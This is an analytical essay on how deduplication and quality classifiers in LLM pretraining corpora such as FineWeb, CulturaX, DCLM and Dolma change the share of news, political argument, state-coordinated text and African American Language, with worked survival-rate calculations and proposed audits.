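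The Olmo 3 team keeps the most recently crawled copy of a duplicated page, as does *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*. In the Japanese corpus, fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 survived deduplication, although much of their text presumably remained in later copies. This rule probably interacts with crawler blocking. If a newspaper began to block Common Crawl in 2023, the archive has only older copies of its articles, and a reprint crawled in 2024 will replace them. The text is then attributed to sites that still allow crawling, which are more often right-leaning or less reliable.

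The order of deduplication and opt-out filtering also affects whether an article stays in the dataset. Suppose five papers carry the same article and three of them object to AI training. If the builder removes the objectors' pages first, deduplication then keeps one of the other two copies. If deduplication runs first and picks a copy at random, there is a 60% chance that it keeps an objector's copy, which the opt-out filter then deletes, leaving no copy of the article.

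### One snapshot or all of them

The FineWeb team first tried deduplicating across all snapshots, which they expected to work better, before settling on deduplicating each one separately. They worked from the newest snapshot to the oldest, removing any text that had already appeared. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall. A model trained on a sample of the remaining text scored little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

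To find out why, the researchers took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication across snapshots and another on text that it had removed. They first deduplicated the removed text within the snapshot, reducing it from about 460 billion tokens to 171 billion. The model trained on the removed text did better. In the samples the researchers read, the surviving text had more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and bad formatting. A page that never reappears in a later snapshot, on any site, is apparently more likely than most to be junk.

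Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's scores. The team hypothesizes that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters, with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried lighter deduplication across the snapshots, such as keeping one document per web address, which removed 71.5% of tokens. All of these methods scored worse than deduplicating each snapshot separately.

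The separate method doesn't preserve every kind of repetition equally, as three invented texts show if we assume that the program finds every copy.

| | Copies in the archive | Left after separate searches | Left after one search of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-tank essay on one site, fetched in 30 snapshots | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Wire story in 50 papers, all fetched in the same 3 snapshots | 150 | 3 | 1 |
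| Blog post, fetched once | 1 | 1 | 1 |

FineWeb's method thus removes most of the weight a text gains from appearing in many outlets, but keeps the weight it gains from staying online. That remaining weight depends on how often Common Crawl revisits the page, which depends partly on how closely other sites link to its domain. Organisations that keep their essays at one address for a decade should therefore gain over newspapers whose old stories move or go behind a paywall. Once a newspaper blocks the crawler, its earlier articles also stop accumulating copies.

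The benchmark result may not hold for every use. *Primus* (2025) describes a cybersecurity corpus drawn from FineWeb. Deduplication shrank a sample of it from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion, and a model trained on the deduplicated text clearly beat one trained on 0.23 billion tokens drawn at random from the same sample. A political subset of FineWeb might contain as much repetition, and an auditor who checked only a random sample could easily overlook it. Penedo and colleagues simulated an archive in which every document appears 100 times, and found that almost every document in a random sample of a billion tokens still appeared only once. An auditor has to search the whole corpus for a text to find out how often it recurs.

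The meaning of "global" deduplication also needs checking. In *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), local deduplication means searching within one source, such as Common Crawl or GitHub, and global deduplication means searching across sources. Builders also split large corpora into shards and search each one separately to save memory. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the number of copies left then depends on how the builder divided the corpus. Li and colleagues made their own reproduction of RefinedWeb, deduplicated in 16 shards. A single MinHash search over the whole reproduction still marked 45% of documents for removal. The same search found none to remove in the official RefinedWeb, which they inferred had been searched as one piece.

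The Olmo 3 team searched for exact copies across the whole pool but ran MinHash, which finds near-copies, separately within each of 32 shards. If documents are assigned to shards at random, five near-copies of the rent story will land in an average of 4.7 different shards, and nearly all of them will stay in the data. An audit should report the number of shards and how the builder assigned documents to them.

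### Giving weight back to copied text

Some dataset builders now keep one copy of each text and use the number of copies they found to decide how often to repeat it. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the scheme behind TxT360, an open corpus. Texts with two to five copies count three times, those with up to 100 count five times, those with up to 1,000 count eight times, and those with more count ten times. A press release on 50 sites would count five times as much as a unique article. It would count 50 times as much in the original crawl, and the same as a unique article after ordinary deduplication. Judging by the proportions in the K2-V2 training mix, about two thirds of its English web text comes from documents that had at least one duplicate.

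*FineWeb2* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 languages other than English, objected that the most heavily copied texts are usually poor and should not get the highest weight. It measured the share of documents its quality rules removed at each cluster size (the number of copies of a text). In French and most other languages checked, the rules removed more than the average share of both unique texts and the most-copied ones. The paper gave a weight of 10 to the cluster size that lost the smallest share, 1 to sizes that lost more than average, and values in between to the rest. Models trained on the reweighted text generally scored better.

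Syndicated news probably falls in the middle range of copy counts, to which this scheme gives the most weight. If the best size were five copies, an article in five newspapers would count ten times, though it appeared only five times in the crawl. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) uses a simpler rule for a corpus of European Portuguese, in which weight rises with the number of copies up to a cap, since very large clusters tend to be spam or boilerplate.

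None of these weights measures how widely a text was syndicated. A cluster of ten can be one page that the crawler visited ten times or one article in ten newspapers. Distinguishing the two requires the addresses and dates of the discarded copies. The RefinedGAW team keeps these with each unique text, and the software behind Fine PT-PT Web can retain all the copies and label each with its cluster. *Southern Newswires* (2025) also keeps every local version of each wire story in old American newspapers and gives the versions a shared number, so that a researcher can see what each editor changed.

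The Olmo 3 team discarded the copy counts. They accept that a high number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but they wanted a corpus with almost no repetition, to which they could then add repeats of the pages that their quality classifier scored highest. Unlike the TxT360 scheme, which gives more weight to an article that many sites carry, Olmo 3 gives more weight to one that the classifier scores highly.

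### How much news is copied

*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) reports that American local newspapers once got more than half of what they printed from wire services and syndicates. The researchers had people read every front-page article from 973 newspapers on four days between 1930 and 1974 and group the articles that came from the same original. In the 1930 and 1974 samples, 43% of articles shared an original with at least one article on another front page.

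These copies often differed considerably. Pairs from the same original had an average similarity of 0.23 when measured on five-word sequences, and 31% of pairs shared no run of 15 words. FineWeb's settings would catch a pair with that similarity about once in 9,000 tries. Much of the difference comes from errors in scanning old newsprint, which web pages don't have, but editors also shortened stories to fit the page.

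The same team then tested web news, using the roughly 13 million articles in C4 from the RealNews sites. A neural network turned each article into a list of numbers, and articles with similar lists counted as copies. This method put 902,000 articles into clusters, while a conventional hashing method with a similarity threshold of 0.8 found only 82,000. When the researchers checked 50 clusters that only the network had found, 20% were mistakes, often updated versions of a story. Even allowing for these mistakes, hashing missed most of the copies.

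The clusters cover about 7% of these articles, a far smaller share than in old newspapers. But C4 is a single snapshot, and its builders had already removed repeated three-line passages, so 7% is not an estimate of how much online news is syndicated. For an audit, the figure matters because it shows how many copies were left after deduplication. The neural method processed 10 million newspaper articles in under 12 hours on one graphics card, so it is practical for the political part of a corpus, though perhaps not for a whole crawl.

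Agency copy is mostly straight reporting, but some centrally written news has a clear slant. Sinclair, a large owner of American television stations, has required its stations to air centrally produced commentary. In 2019, Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found that stations covered more national politics and moved to the right after Sinclair bought them. The commentary enters a text corpus only if the stations post it as text, and how much reaches Common Crawl is unknown.

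Networks of partisan websites that resemble local newspapers publish the same stories on multiple sites. In 2019, Priyanjana Bengani of Columbia University's Tow Center traced at least 450 such sites. Over two weeks, 189 of them published about 15,000 different stories, or more than 50,000 counting repeats. If a crawler collected everything, perfect deduplication would remove about 70% of these documents but keep one copy of every story. Many of the stories were automated reports built from public data, so MinHash might also merge different stories that share a template.

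### State-coordinated text in CulturaX

Chinese state media provide the best evidence of how centrally written text gets through deduplication. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues began by measuring how much state media text CulturaX contains. They gathered about 423,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They then searched 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for overlapping text.

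More than 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated text. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, about 3% to 24% matched, depending on the search term, while the rate for documents about football or the weather was close to the overall rate. The same kind of search with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles matched only 0.13% of CulturaX, so the state-coordinated text was about twelve times as common.

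A match here means that two documents share passages. The cut-off was a cosine similarity of 0.2 on five-word sequences, which for two texts of equal length means that they have 20% of their sequences in common. Two research assistants read samples of pairs just above the cut-off and judged that in 86% and 95% of them, respectively, the documents had copied from each other or from a common source. Most matched documents contained only sections of the state text, often on pages that combined several unrelated items. Some of the overlap is standard official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese internet.

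All of this text had already survived deduplication. Nguyen and colleagues had run MinHash on each language in CulturaX with a similarity threshold of 0.8, and then removed documents that shared a web address. The first step cut the Chinese part from 258 million documents to 222 million, and the second cut it to 219 million. The 0.8 threshold requires a much closer match than the one Waight and colleagues used. If a site pastes a 400-word scripted article into a page of 2,000 words, the Jaccard similarity is 396/1,996, or about 0.2, so MinHash would keep the page. The cosine similarity is 0.45, so the search by Waight and colleagues would count it.

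The 3.1 million matches thus show how much partly copied text deduplication left behind, but not how much it removed. Repeating the search on CulturaX's sources as they were before deduplication would show whether it removed more or less of the state-coordinated text than of other Chinese text. It would have removed no state-coordinated text in languages with 100,000 documents or fewer, because Nguyen and colleagues skipped deduplication for those languages to preserve what little text there was.

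Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches together supplied about 21,000 documents. They included the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading novels. Blocking state outlets by name would therefore have removed only a small part of this text.

Deduplication may have lowered the 12.2% figure. If a newspaper and a machine manufacturer's website carried the same article, CulturaX might have kept only the manufacturer's copy. Waight and colleagues make the same point about Wikipedia, whose text can be missing from a count of web addresses because deduplication kept a copy from another site. The figure reflects where the surviving copies were found, and state outlets may have held a larger share of the text in the crawl before deduplication. The figure is also probably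 too low because the team's list of government and news sites was incomplete.

### Which side loses weight

Deduplication can be defended as a political safeguard because copies aren't independent opinions. If a company has its 100 stations read a script, or a ministry orders 100 newspapers to print one, the number of copies reflects ownership or power. Counting the text once stops anyone from gaining influence over a model by buying more websites. It also makes the model less likely to memorise the text, since memorisation increases with repetition.

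But many copies result from separate decisions. When 300 editors choose the same agency report over others, their choices are some evidence of its reliability and reach. Deduplication gives that report the same weight as a rumour on a single blog, and FineWeb's results suggest that text found in only one place is often worse. Removing every extra copy also makes the corpus a poor record of what people in a given year were likely to have read.

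The second objection seems stronger because it concerns the purpose of the safeguard. Newspapers that license agency copy mostly print it openly and with few changes, so a program can find the duplicates. A propagandist who changes a few words in every sentence has a good chance of escaping detection, and language models have made such rewriting almost free. Deduplication may therefore reduce the weight of wire services more than that of people who hide the common origin of their text. The CulturaX matches are consistent with this, although Chinese sites may have reused official phrases without meaning to hide anything.

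No published study seems to have measured whether deduplication removes more left-leaning or right-leaning content. The nearest related result is about readers' comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that deduplication did not change how often pages with comments survived curation.

A first measurement would be fairly simple. If a program keeps one document from each cluster, the share of left-leaning text that survives is 1 divided by the average number of copies of a left-leaning text, counting unique texts as one copy. The same holds for the right. The relative survival is therefore

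(average copies per right-leaning text) / (average copies per left-leaning text)

If right-leaning texts average 2.0 copies and left-leaning ones 1.5, deduplication has a relative survival of 1.33 in favour of the left. An auditor only has to label one document per cluster, because near-copies usually share a slant. FineWeb2 is a convenient place to start, because its builders saved the size of each cluster and also released the version from before quality filtering. A few very large clusters could dominate the averages, so the auditor should report the result with and without them. Centrist text needs its own figure, because news agency reports are probably both the most copied political text and the least partisan.

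Another possible test is to put the same political questions to models trained with and without deduplication. The research group EleutherAI has publicly released its Pythia models in such pairs, one trained on The Pile and one on a deduplicated version. Comparing them would require few resources, but no such comparison seems to have been published. The results would be hard to interpret because both models in a pair were trained on the same number of tokens, which meant making about one and a half passes through the smaller, deduplicated corpus. And because most of The Pile comes from sources other than Common Crawl, finding no difference would be weak evidence about corpora made almost entirely from web pages.

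## Quality classifiers and whose writing they keep

A quality classifier, which usually runs after deduplication, is a set of numerical weights that a program has learned from examples. An auditor can't read the weights like a list of blocked words and has to test the classifier to find out what it keeps. Researchers have run such classifiers on school newspapers, personal websites and dialect, and have measured how they change the mix of topics in a corpus. Most of this work is about class, place and genre, and drawing conclusions about left and right from it requires several further assumptions.

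### What builders count as good text

Most quality classifiers compare each page with a reference text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from random Common Crawl pages. The Pile used only an enlarged version of OpenWebText as its reference text. Meta's LLaMA team used pages that Wikipedia articles cite, and discarded any page that wasn't classified as one of them. The DCLM team used OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, together with answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

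In the simplest version, each word or pair of words has a weight, positive if it is commoner in the reference text than in the crawl and negative if it is rarer. The program adds up the weights on a page and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what such a score measures. If the builders train on equal numbers of reference texts and crawled pages, and the classifier is as good as it can be, a page x gets the score

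s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))

where p_ref(x) is how likely a page like x is in the reference text and p_crawl(x) how likely it is in the crawl. Suppose that biographies make up 4% of the reference text and 1% of the crawl, while news reports make up 20% of both. If the classifier could see nothing else, biographies would score 0.8 and news reports 0.5, even though the reference text has five times as many news reports.

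A filter's effect on slant likewise depends on how the reference text compares with the crawl. Suppose the reference text has three left-leaning pages for each right-leaning one. Left-leaning text will tend to score higher if the crawl's ratio is two to one, and right-leaning text will tend to score higher if it is four to one. An auditor therefore can't show that a filter favours the left from a left-leaning reference text alone, and also needs the ratio in the crawl. Real classifiers respond to words rather than slant itself, so either effect would probably be weaker than the ratios suggest.

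CCNet, a pipeline that Guillaume Wenzek and colleagues published in 2019, makes no comparison with the crawl. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia to predict each word from the four before it, and scored web pages by how badly the model predicted them. The measure is called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ))

Here N is the number of words on the page and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave the i-th word. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/300, the perplexity is 300. Builders then keep the third, or the two thirds, of pages with the lowest perplexity. A summary of the rent bill ("the bill would limit annual increases to 5 percent") probably has much lower perplexity under such a model than a tenant's post about it that is full of slang and half-finished sentences.

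The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from a language model's ratings rather than from a reference text. The FineWeb team prompted the model, Llama-3-70B, to rate sample pages by how useful they would be for teaching in primary and grade school. A page needs three points to pass, and it earns the third if it introduces concepts that belong in a school curriculum. The classifier predicts these ratings from a numerical summary of each page's text, as *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) translated the prompt and kept its focus on educational value, because language models rated pages inconsistently when asked about "text quality" in general. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose builders kept the top 50% of pages by a similar educational score in one phase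 of training and the top 35% in the next.

A rubric for educational value affects which political pages pass, even though it has no political criteria. An explainer on the history of rent control is more likely to pass than a report that a committee voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday, because the explainer looks more like school material.

Quality classifiers respond to style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, rewrote documents in the style of Wikipedia and scored them again with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. About 7% of the documents they evaluated failed the filter in their original form but would have passed after the rewrite. That is a large share, since the filter normally keeps only about a tenth of the text. An organisation with professional editors can therefore get a weak argument through the filter when a blogger's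 version of the same argument would fail.

### GPT-3's sampling rule

Most builders keep every page above a cut-off. OpenAI wanted to keep a few low-scoring pages too, so the GPT-3 team drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare. They kept the page if the number was larger than 1 − s. With the setting they used, the chance that the number exceeds x is (1 + x)^(−9), so a page with score s stays with probability

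P(s) = (2 − s)^(−9)

| Score | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.75 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 1 | 100% |

Under this rule, small differences in score noticeably change a page's chance of being kept. Raising a score from 0.50 to 0.51 increases that chance by about 6%, since (1.50/1.49)^9 = 1.06. The same 0.01 increase raises the chance by about 5% near the bottom of the scale and by more than 8% near 0.9. If left-leaning pages all scored 0.55 and right-leaning pages all scored 0.50, a left-leaning page would be (1.50/1.45)^9 = 1.36 times as likely to be kept.

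The curve is so steep that an average score is a poor guide to how much text the rule keeps. If every article in a newspaper scores 0.5, the rule keeps 2.6% of them. If half score 1 and half score 0, the average is the same but the rule keeps 50%. Research on this filter mostly reports averages, so survival rates estimated from them are rough.

### School newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter, which OpenAI has not released. They trained a logistic regression on two sets of 240 million words each. The reference set drew equally on OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a books collection, and the other set came from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The replica distinguished held-out reference text from crawled text 92% of the time.

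The researchers then needed traceable writing from many parts of the country, so they collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 on the websites of 1,410 US high-school newspapers. They matched each school to census data on its area. School newspapers are useful here because the genre stays roughly constant while the writers' circumstances vary. The sample isn't random, since it includes only schools that used one website template.

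Average scores were higher for newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, and from counties that leaned Democratic. Because these traits go together, the researchers fitted a regression to 968 schools. With the other factors held constant, scores were about one point higher (out of 100) for each 14-percentage-point increase in the share of the county's people living in urban areas, 17-point increase in the share of adults with a college degree, doubling of home values, or quadrupling of school size. Public schools scored 1.5 points above private ones.

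Each effect is small, but they add up. Suppose one school has 400 students in a county that is 90% rural, where 15% of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $100,000. Another has 1,600 students in a county that is 5% rural, where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $800,000. The regression predicts that the second school's newspaper would score about 13 points higher. If the scores were 0.20 and 0.33, the second school's articles would be almost twice as likely to stay in the corpus under GPT-3's rule. But the model explains only 14% of the variation between schools (R² = 0.14), so a school's area is a weak predictor of its newspaper's score.

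The paper's main regression leaves out politics, but a version in the appendix includes the Republican share of the county's 2016 presidential vote. That share had a strong negative association with the score (a coefficient of −0.114, p < 0.001). Other things being equal, a county where Donald Trump won 70% of the vote would have scores 4.6 points lower than one where he won 30%. With vote share included, the effects of rural population and home values shrank and were no longer significant, while the effect of education remained, and R² rose to 0.164.

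Gururangan and colleagues preferred the model without vote share. They argue that the 2016 election was unusual, and that wealth and geography explain students' writing more plausibly than their parents' politics do. That view of the cause is reasonable, but a loss of writing from Republican counties matters for an audit whatever the cause. The regression also can't separate these influences well, because rural counties are so often Republican.

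### Subject, style and accuracy

An article's topic affected its score far more than where it came from. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces from the same newspapers, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food and restaurants, after adjusting for length and pronouns. Pieces about sports scored 25 points higher than those about food. If a food piece scored 0.25 and an election piece 0.60, the election piece would be about seven times as likely to pass the filter. These topics probably score higher because news sites, which dominate OpenWebText, write a lot about presidents and teams. The result concerns how much political text the filter keeps, not which side that text takes, because an attack on Trump and a defence of him use much the same names.

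Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. A 5-point drop from 0.5 to 0.45 cuts an article's chance of being kept by about a quarter. The pronoun effect could change how issues are framed in the training data, because a tenant writing about her own rent has to use the first person, while an economist writing about the same rent can avoid it.

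Filter scores for essays from an English-language exam also depended on subject. Gururangan and colleagues scored 12,100 graded essays and found a correlation of only 0.12 between grade and filter score. The exam question mattered much more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, and essays on whether students should learn ideas before facts averaged 0.04. At those averages, an essay on the first question would be about 50 times as likely to enter GPT-3's training data as an essay on the second.

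The most important test for political content is the one on news. The researchers compared about 9,900 articles from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting with 7,700 from outlets it rates low, and found no significant difference in the distribution of scores (p = 0.085). With samples this large, a p-value even slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold means that the two distributions were almost identical. The share of articles below any given score differed between the two groups by no more than about two percentage points. The filter responded to whether text read like news, and fabricated news usually does. An article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93, which gives it a 54% chance of passing the filter.

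### Personal and organisational websites

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of writers. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to work out who ran each site and what its subject was, and then filtered one other page from the same site. They tested ten filters: four classifiers trained on different reference texts, the perplexity filter, a set of hand-written rules, and four programs that identify English. For most of the filters, they compared which groups of sites would keep the largest share of their pages if only the top-scoring 10% of all pages stayed. A filter that ignored a site's subject would keep 10% of every group. They also compared which groups would lose the largest share if only the bottom 10% were removed.

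| Filter | Group of sites | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's reference texts | News and media | 27% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media | 32% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media | 28% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Churches and religion | 14% |
| Wikipedia articles (classifier) | News and media | 17% |
| Wikipedia articles (perplexity) | Churches and religion | 19% |

News sites gain under every classifier trained on a reference text. The perplexity filter keeps religious sites more than any other topic except law and research, which is evidence against the common suspicion that quality filters work against religious writing in general. The two filters trained on Wikipedia ranked topics quite differently (a correlation of only 0.38), so an auditor needs to know a filter's method as well as its reference text.

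The GPT-3 replica kept 38% of pages by people who called themselves correspondents, 34% for historians, and 32% for both reporters and atheists. Lucy and colleagues also extracted the role "activist", but it isn't among the ten roles that any filter favoured or disfavoured most, and they give no rate for it.

When set to remove only the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, the replica removed 24% of pages by realtors and 18% of those from real-estate sites. Most of these are probably sales pages. But a landlords' association may use much of the same vocabulary, while a tenants' union writes more like a campaign or a local news site. If so, a filter aimed at property advertisements could remove more of one side of the rent debate than the other, though nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

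Lucy and colleagues also tested whether filters favour people of higher status. The correlation between an occupation's prestige and its average score was between 0.17 and 0.23 for all five model-based quality filters, so prestige accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in average scores between occupations. Salary was significantly related only to the results of the perplexity filter and the hand-written rules. Individuals did better than organisations under nearly every filter, contrary to what the researchers expected. The GPT-3 replica, for example, kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'. In regressions that included topic, region, length and type of author, topic usually had the largest effects. Topic also mattered more than location for the school newspapers.

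### African American Language

Filters seem to treat writers most differently based on dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "he running" is grammatical. They took about 235,000 web documents from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus. A dialect classifier had labelled half of these documents as African American Language and half as White Mainstream English. They ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on both halves, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, which is surprising, since Wikipedia contains very little of the dialect.

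They also measured its share of documents in finished corpora, which was 0.12% in RefinedWeb, 0.03% in a sample of FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter apparently cut the share to about a thirtieth of its level in FineWeb.

The direction of this result is credible, but the labels make its size uncertain. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check C4 documents that the dialect classifier had flagged. They found features of the dialect in only 31% of the documents the classifier was 80% to 90% sure about, and in 23% of those above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of rappers. The filter test used documents above 80%. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, most of its supposed African American Language was something else, and some of what the filters removed was keyword spam that any filter should remove. The documents were also shorter than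 the mainstream ones (510 tokens on average against 785), and many filters give shorter pages lower scores.

In a second test, the researchers used interview transcripts, song lyrics and tweets, which have more reliable dialect labels. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the interviews higher than the lyrics or tweets. The test included no mainstream English for comparison, so it shows differences by genre but not how large the dialect penalty is.

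### Politics and news under newer classifiers

Today's classifiers differ a good deal from GPT-3's. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how two of them change the mix of text. They took 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl that had passed rule-based filters and deduplication, and trained small models to label each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They then selected the best-scoring 30 billion tokens (15%) twice, once with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and once with DCLM's.

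| Share of the text | Before | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topic* | | | |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| *Format* | | | |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Press releases and other organisational news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Essays, editorials and long reads | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
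| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |

Both classifiers increased the share of politics and reduced the share of news articles. Since each kept 15% of the text overall, the table can also be used to calculate how much of each format they kept. DCLM's classifier kept about 15% × 3.9/9.0 = 6.5% of news articles and 25% of essays and editorials. FineWeb-Edu's kept 11% of news articles and 31% of essays and editorials. The Ohio newspaper's editorial on the rent cap would therefore have been about three to four times as likely to be kept as its news report. The press releases from the tenants' union and the landlords' association would have had little chance under DCLM's classifier, which kept less than 3% of that format.

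If these rates hold within politics, modern filtering produces a corpus with more political argument and less political reporting. This is an inference, because Wettig and colleagues give shares by topic and by format but not for the two combined. The essay category also includes obituaries and memoirs. DCLM's increase in comment sections may come from its use of Reddit answers as reference text, and comments are among the most opinionated kinds of political text.

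These shifts reverse part of what the older filters did. A GPT-3-style classifier strongly favoured news sites because they supplied much of its reference text, while DCLM's reference text has hardly any journalism. An auditor therefore can't apply the results from the school newspapers to a corpus filtered in 2026.

These changes in topic can also shift the left-to-right ratio. Suppose, using invented shares, that left-leaning text is 65% general politics, 30% science and environment, and 5% religion, while right-leaning text is 65% general politics, 10% science and environment, and 25% religion. If each topic grows or shrinks as in the table, left-leaning text would survive FineWeb-Edu's filter at about 1.3 times the rate of right-leaning text, and DCLM's at about 1.1 times. The boost to religion offsets part of the boost to science. If the left-leaning text had less science and the right-leaning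 text had more religion, FineWeb-Edu's tilt would shrink and eventually reverse.

Wettig and colleagues tested how much of the classifiers' effect such shifts explain. They built corpora with the same mix of topics and formats as each filter's output, but picked the pages within each group at random. This recovered 84% of the improvement in benchmark scores for FineWeb-Edu, but only 35% for DCLM. FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore acts largely as a preference for certain topics and formats, and an auditor who adjusts for both may find that most of any political tilt disappears. The effect of DCLM's classifier depends more on which pages it picks within each group, so a tilt could remain after the same adjustment.

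### From class to party

Critics of quality filters sometimes conclude from these findings that the filters favour the left, on the grounds that they favour educated city dwellers and that educated city dwellers vote Democratic. The full argument needs four premises.

1. The filter gives lower scores to writing from poorer, more rural or less educated places.
2. Web writers from those places lean further right than other web writers.
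3. The difference in scores also holds for their political writing.
4. Differences in topic and genre don't cancel it.

Gururangan and colleagues found small effects that support the claim about places, but only for one filter and one genre. Writers from such places may not lean right themselves, because vote shares describe voters, and a small minority of people write most web text. Much conservative commentary also comes from professionals in big cities. *National Review* and the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal* are both edited in New York, and nothing suggests that a quality classifier would give their prose low scores.

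Even where vote shares do describe the writers, the effect is smaller for individual writers than for counties. Suppose half of all writers live in counties that are 70% Democratic and half in counties that are 70% Republican. Going by the school-newspaper regression, and assuming scores around 0.3, GPT-3's rule would keep text from the Democratic counties about 1.27 times as often as text from the Republican ones. But because each county has writers from both parties, Democrats' text would survive at a rate proportional to 0.7 × 1.27 + 0.3 = 1.19, and Republicans' at 0.3 × 1.27 + 0.7 = 1.08. If every premise held, Democrats' text might therefore be kept about 1.10 times as often as Republicans'. The difference could be larger if Republican writers also scored lower than Democratic ones in the same county, which nobody has measured.

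The premise about political writing is the weakest. School newspapers mostly cover sports, exams and school events, and filtering out a low-scoring report on a homecoming game removes no political content. In the one test on news outlets, those with poor factual records, which are more often on the right in the United States, scored the same as reliable ones.

A filter that removes African American Language removes writing by people who are mostly on the left, since Black Americans vote overwhelmingly Democratic. The rule of thumb that low-status language means right-leaning authors is therefore wrong for this dialect, although no corpus contains enough of it to change the overall ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text.

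The share of news documents from left-leaning outlets is a rough check on whether quality classifiers favour them. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of the documents they could match to a rated outlet in RefinedWeb, whose builders used no quality classifier, and 84.6% in Dolma 3, whose builders used one. The left-to-right ratio was therefore lower in Dolma 3 (5.5) than in RefinedWeb (6.1), whereas a classifier that strongly favoured left-leaning outlets would probably have raised it. However, the two corpora draw on different snapshots, and many large newspapers began to block crawlers in between, which could have hidden a moderate effect.

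The inference from class to party is plausible for GPT-3's filter, with a modest effect, but close to untested for the filters in use today. Testing it would not be hard, because Wettig and colleagues have released their corpus with topic and format labels and scored it with both classifiers. An auditor could add slant labels to a sample and calculate relative survival for each filter within each topic.

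### The case for filtering

Model builders can fairly reply that filtered text makes better models. Wettig and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on equal amounts of text and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks. The model trained on text processed only with the basic rules and deduplication scored 51.6%, the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection 54.2%, and the one trained on DCLM's 55.1%. On MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, the scores were 30.3%, 34.3% and 33.4%, in the same order. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports a significant improvement over random sampling on eight common tasks, for models trained on 172 billion tokens.

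Despite the improvement, the filtered models did worse in some ways, not all of which are visible in the benchmark average. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored lower than the one trained on unfiltered data on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (56.0% against 57.5%), and on questions about social situations. Both filtered models were also worse at predicting ordinary web text. Perplexity on held-out pages from the original corpus was 14.7 for FineWeb-Edu and 14.0 for DCLM, compared with 12.1 without a filter. These losses may not matter to a builder who wants a model to pass exams, but they might matter to one who wants it to represent how people argue about rent control.

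Filtering too aggressively can also make models worse on later tasks, as Leo Gao found in 2021 with a GPT-3-style filter. Experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues help explain why likeness to good text is an unreliable goal. They trained models on progressively stricter selections, using several reference texts in turn. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the selection became stricter. But for most reference texts, the models' ability to predict the reference text improved up to a point and then got worse. Under the strictest selections, it was sometimes worse than with no filter. If the filter worked by finding text like the reference text, stricter selection should have made the models better at predicting it.

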